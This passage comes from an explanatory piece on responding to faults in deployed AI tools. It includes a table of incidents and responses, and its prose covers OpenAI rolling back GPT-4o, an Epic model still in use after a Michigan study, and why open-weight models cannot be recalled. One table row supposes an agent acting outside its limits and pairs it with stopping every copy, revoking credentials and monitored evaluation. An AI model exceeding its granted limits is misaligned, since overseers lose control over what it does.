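| The tool may have caused a serious injury | Suspend it and return to usual care | All stages, starting with stored records |
| An agent acts outside its limits | Stop every copy and revoke its credentials | A check of the sandbox, then a monitored evaluation |
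| The vendor supplies a new version | Keep using the old one if it is safe | A silent trial of the new version alongside the old one |

After finding a fault, the team should reproduce it and add it to the tests for every later version. It then needs to try the repaired tool on new cases, as the Toronto team did with its kidney model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would expand its evaluations, which helps catch the same fault if it returns. It also said it would give more users a way to test models before release, which may help catch different faults.

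Other organizations that use the tool also need to know about the fault. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first Epic model four years after the Michigan study. Some may have had better results than Michigan, but each had good reason to check. Because a vendor knows who its customers are, it could require them to repeat a local test or move to the new version by a fixed date.

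A developer that runs a model on its own computers can go further and restore an earlier version for everyone, as OpenAI did. Nobody can do this once a developer has published a model's weights, because users keep their own copies. The developer can use faults found later to improve the next version, but people can keep using the faulty one indefinitely.
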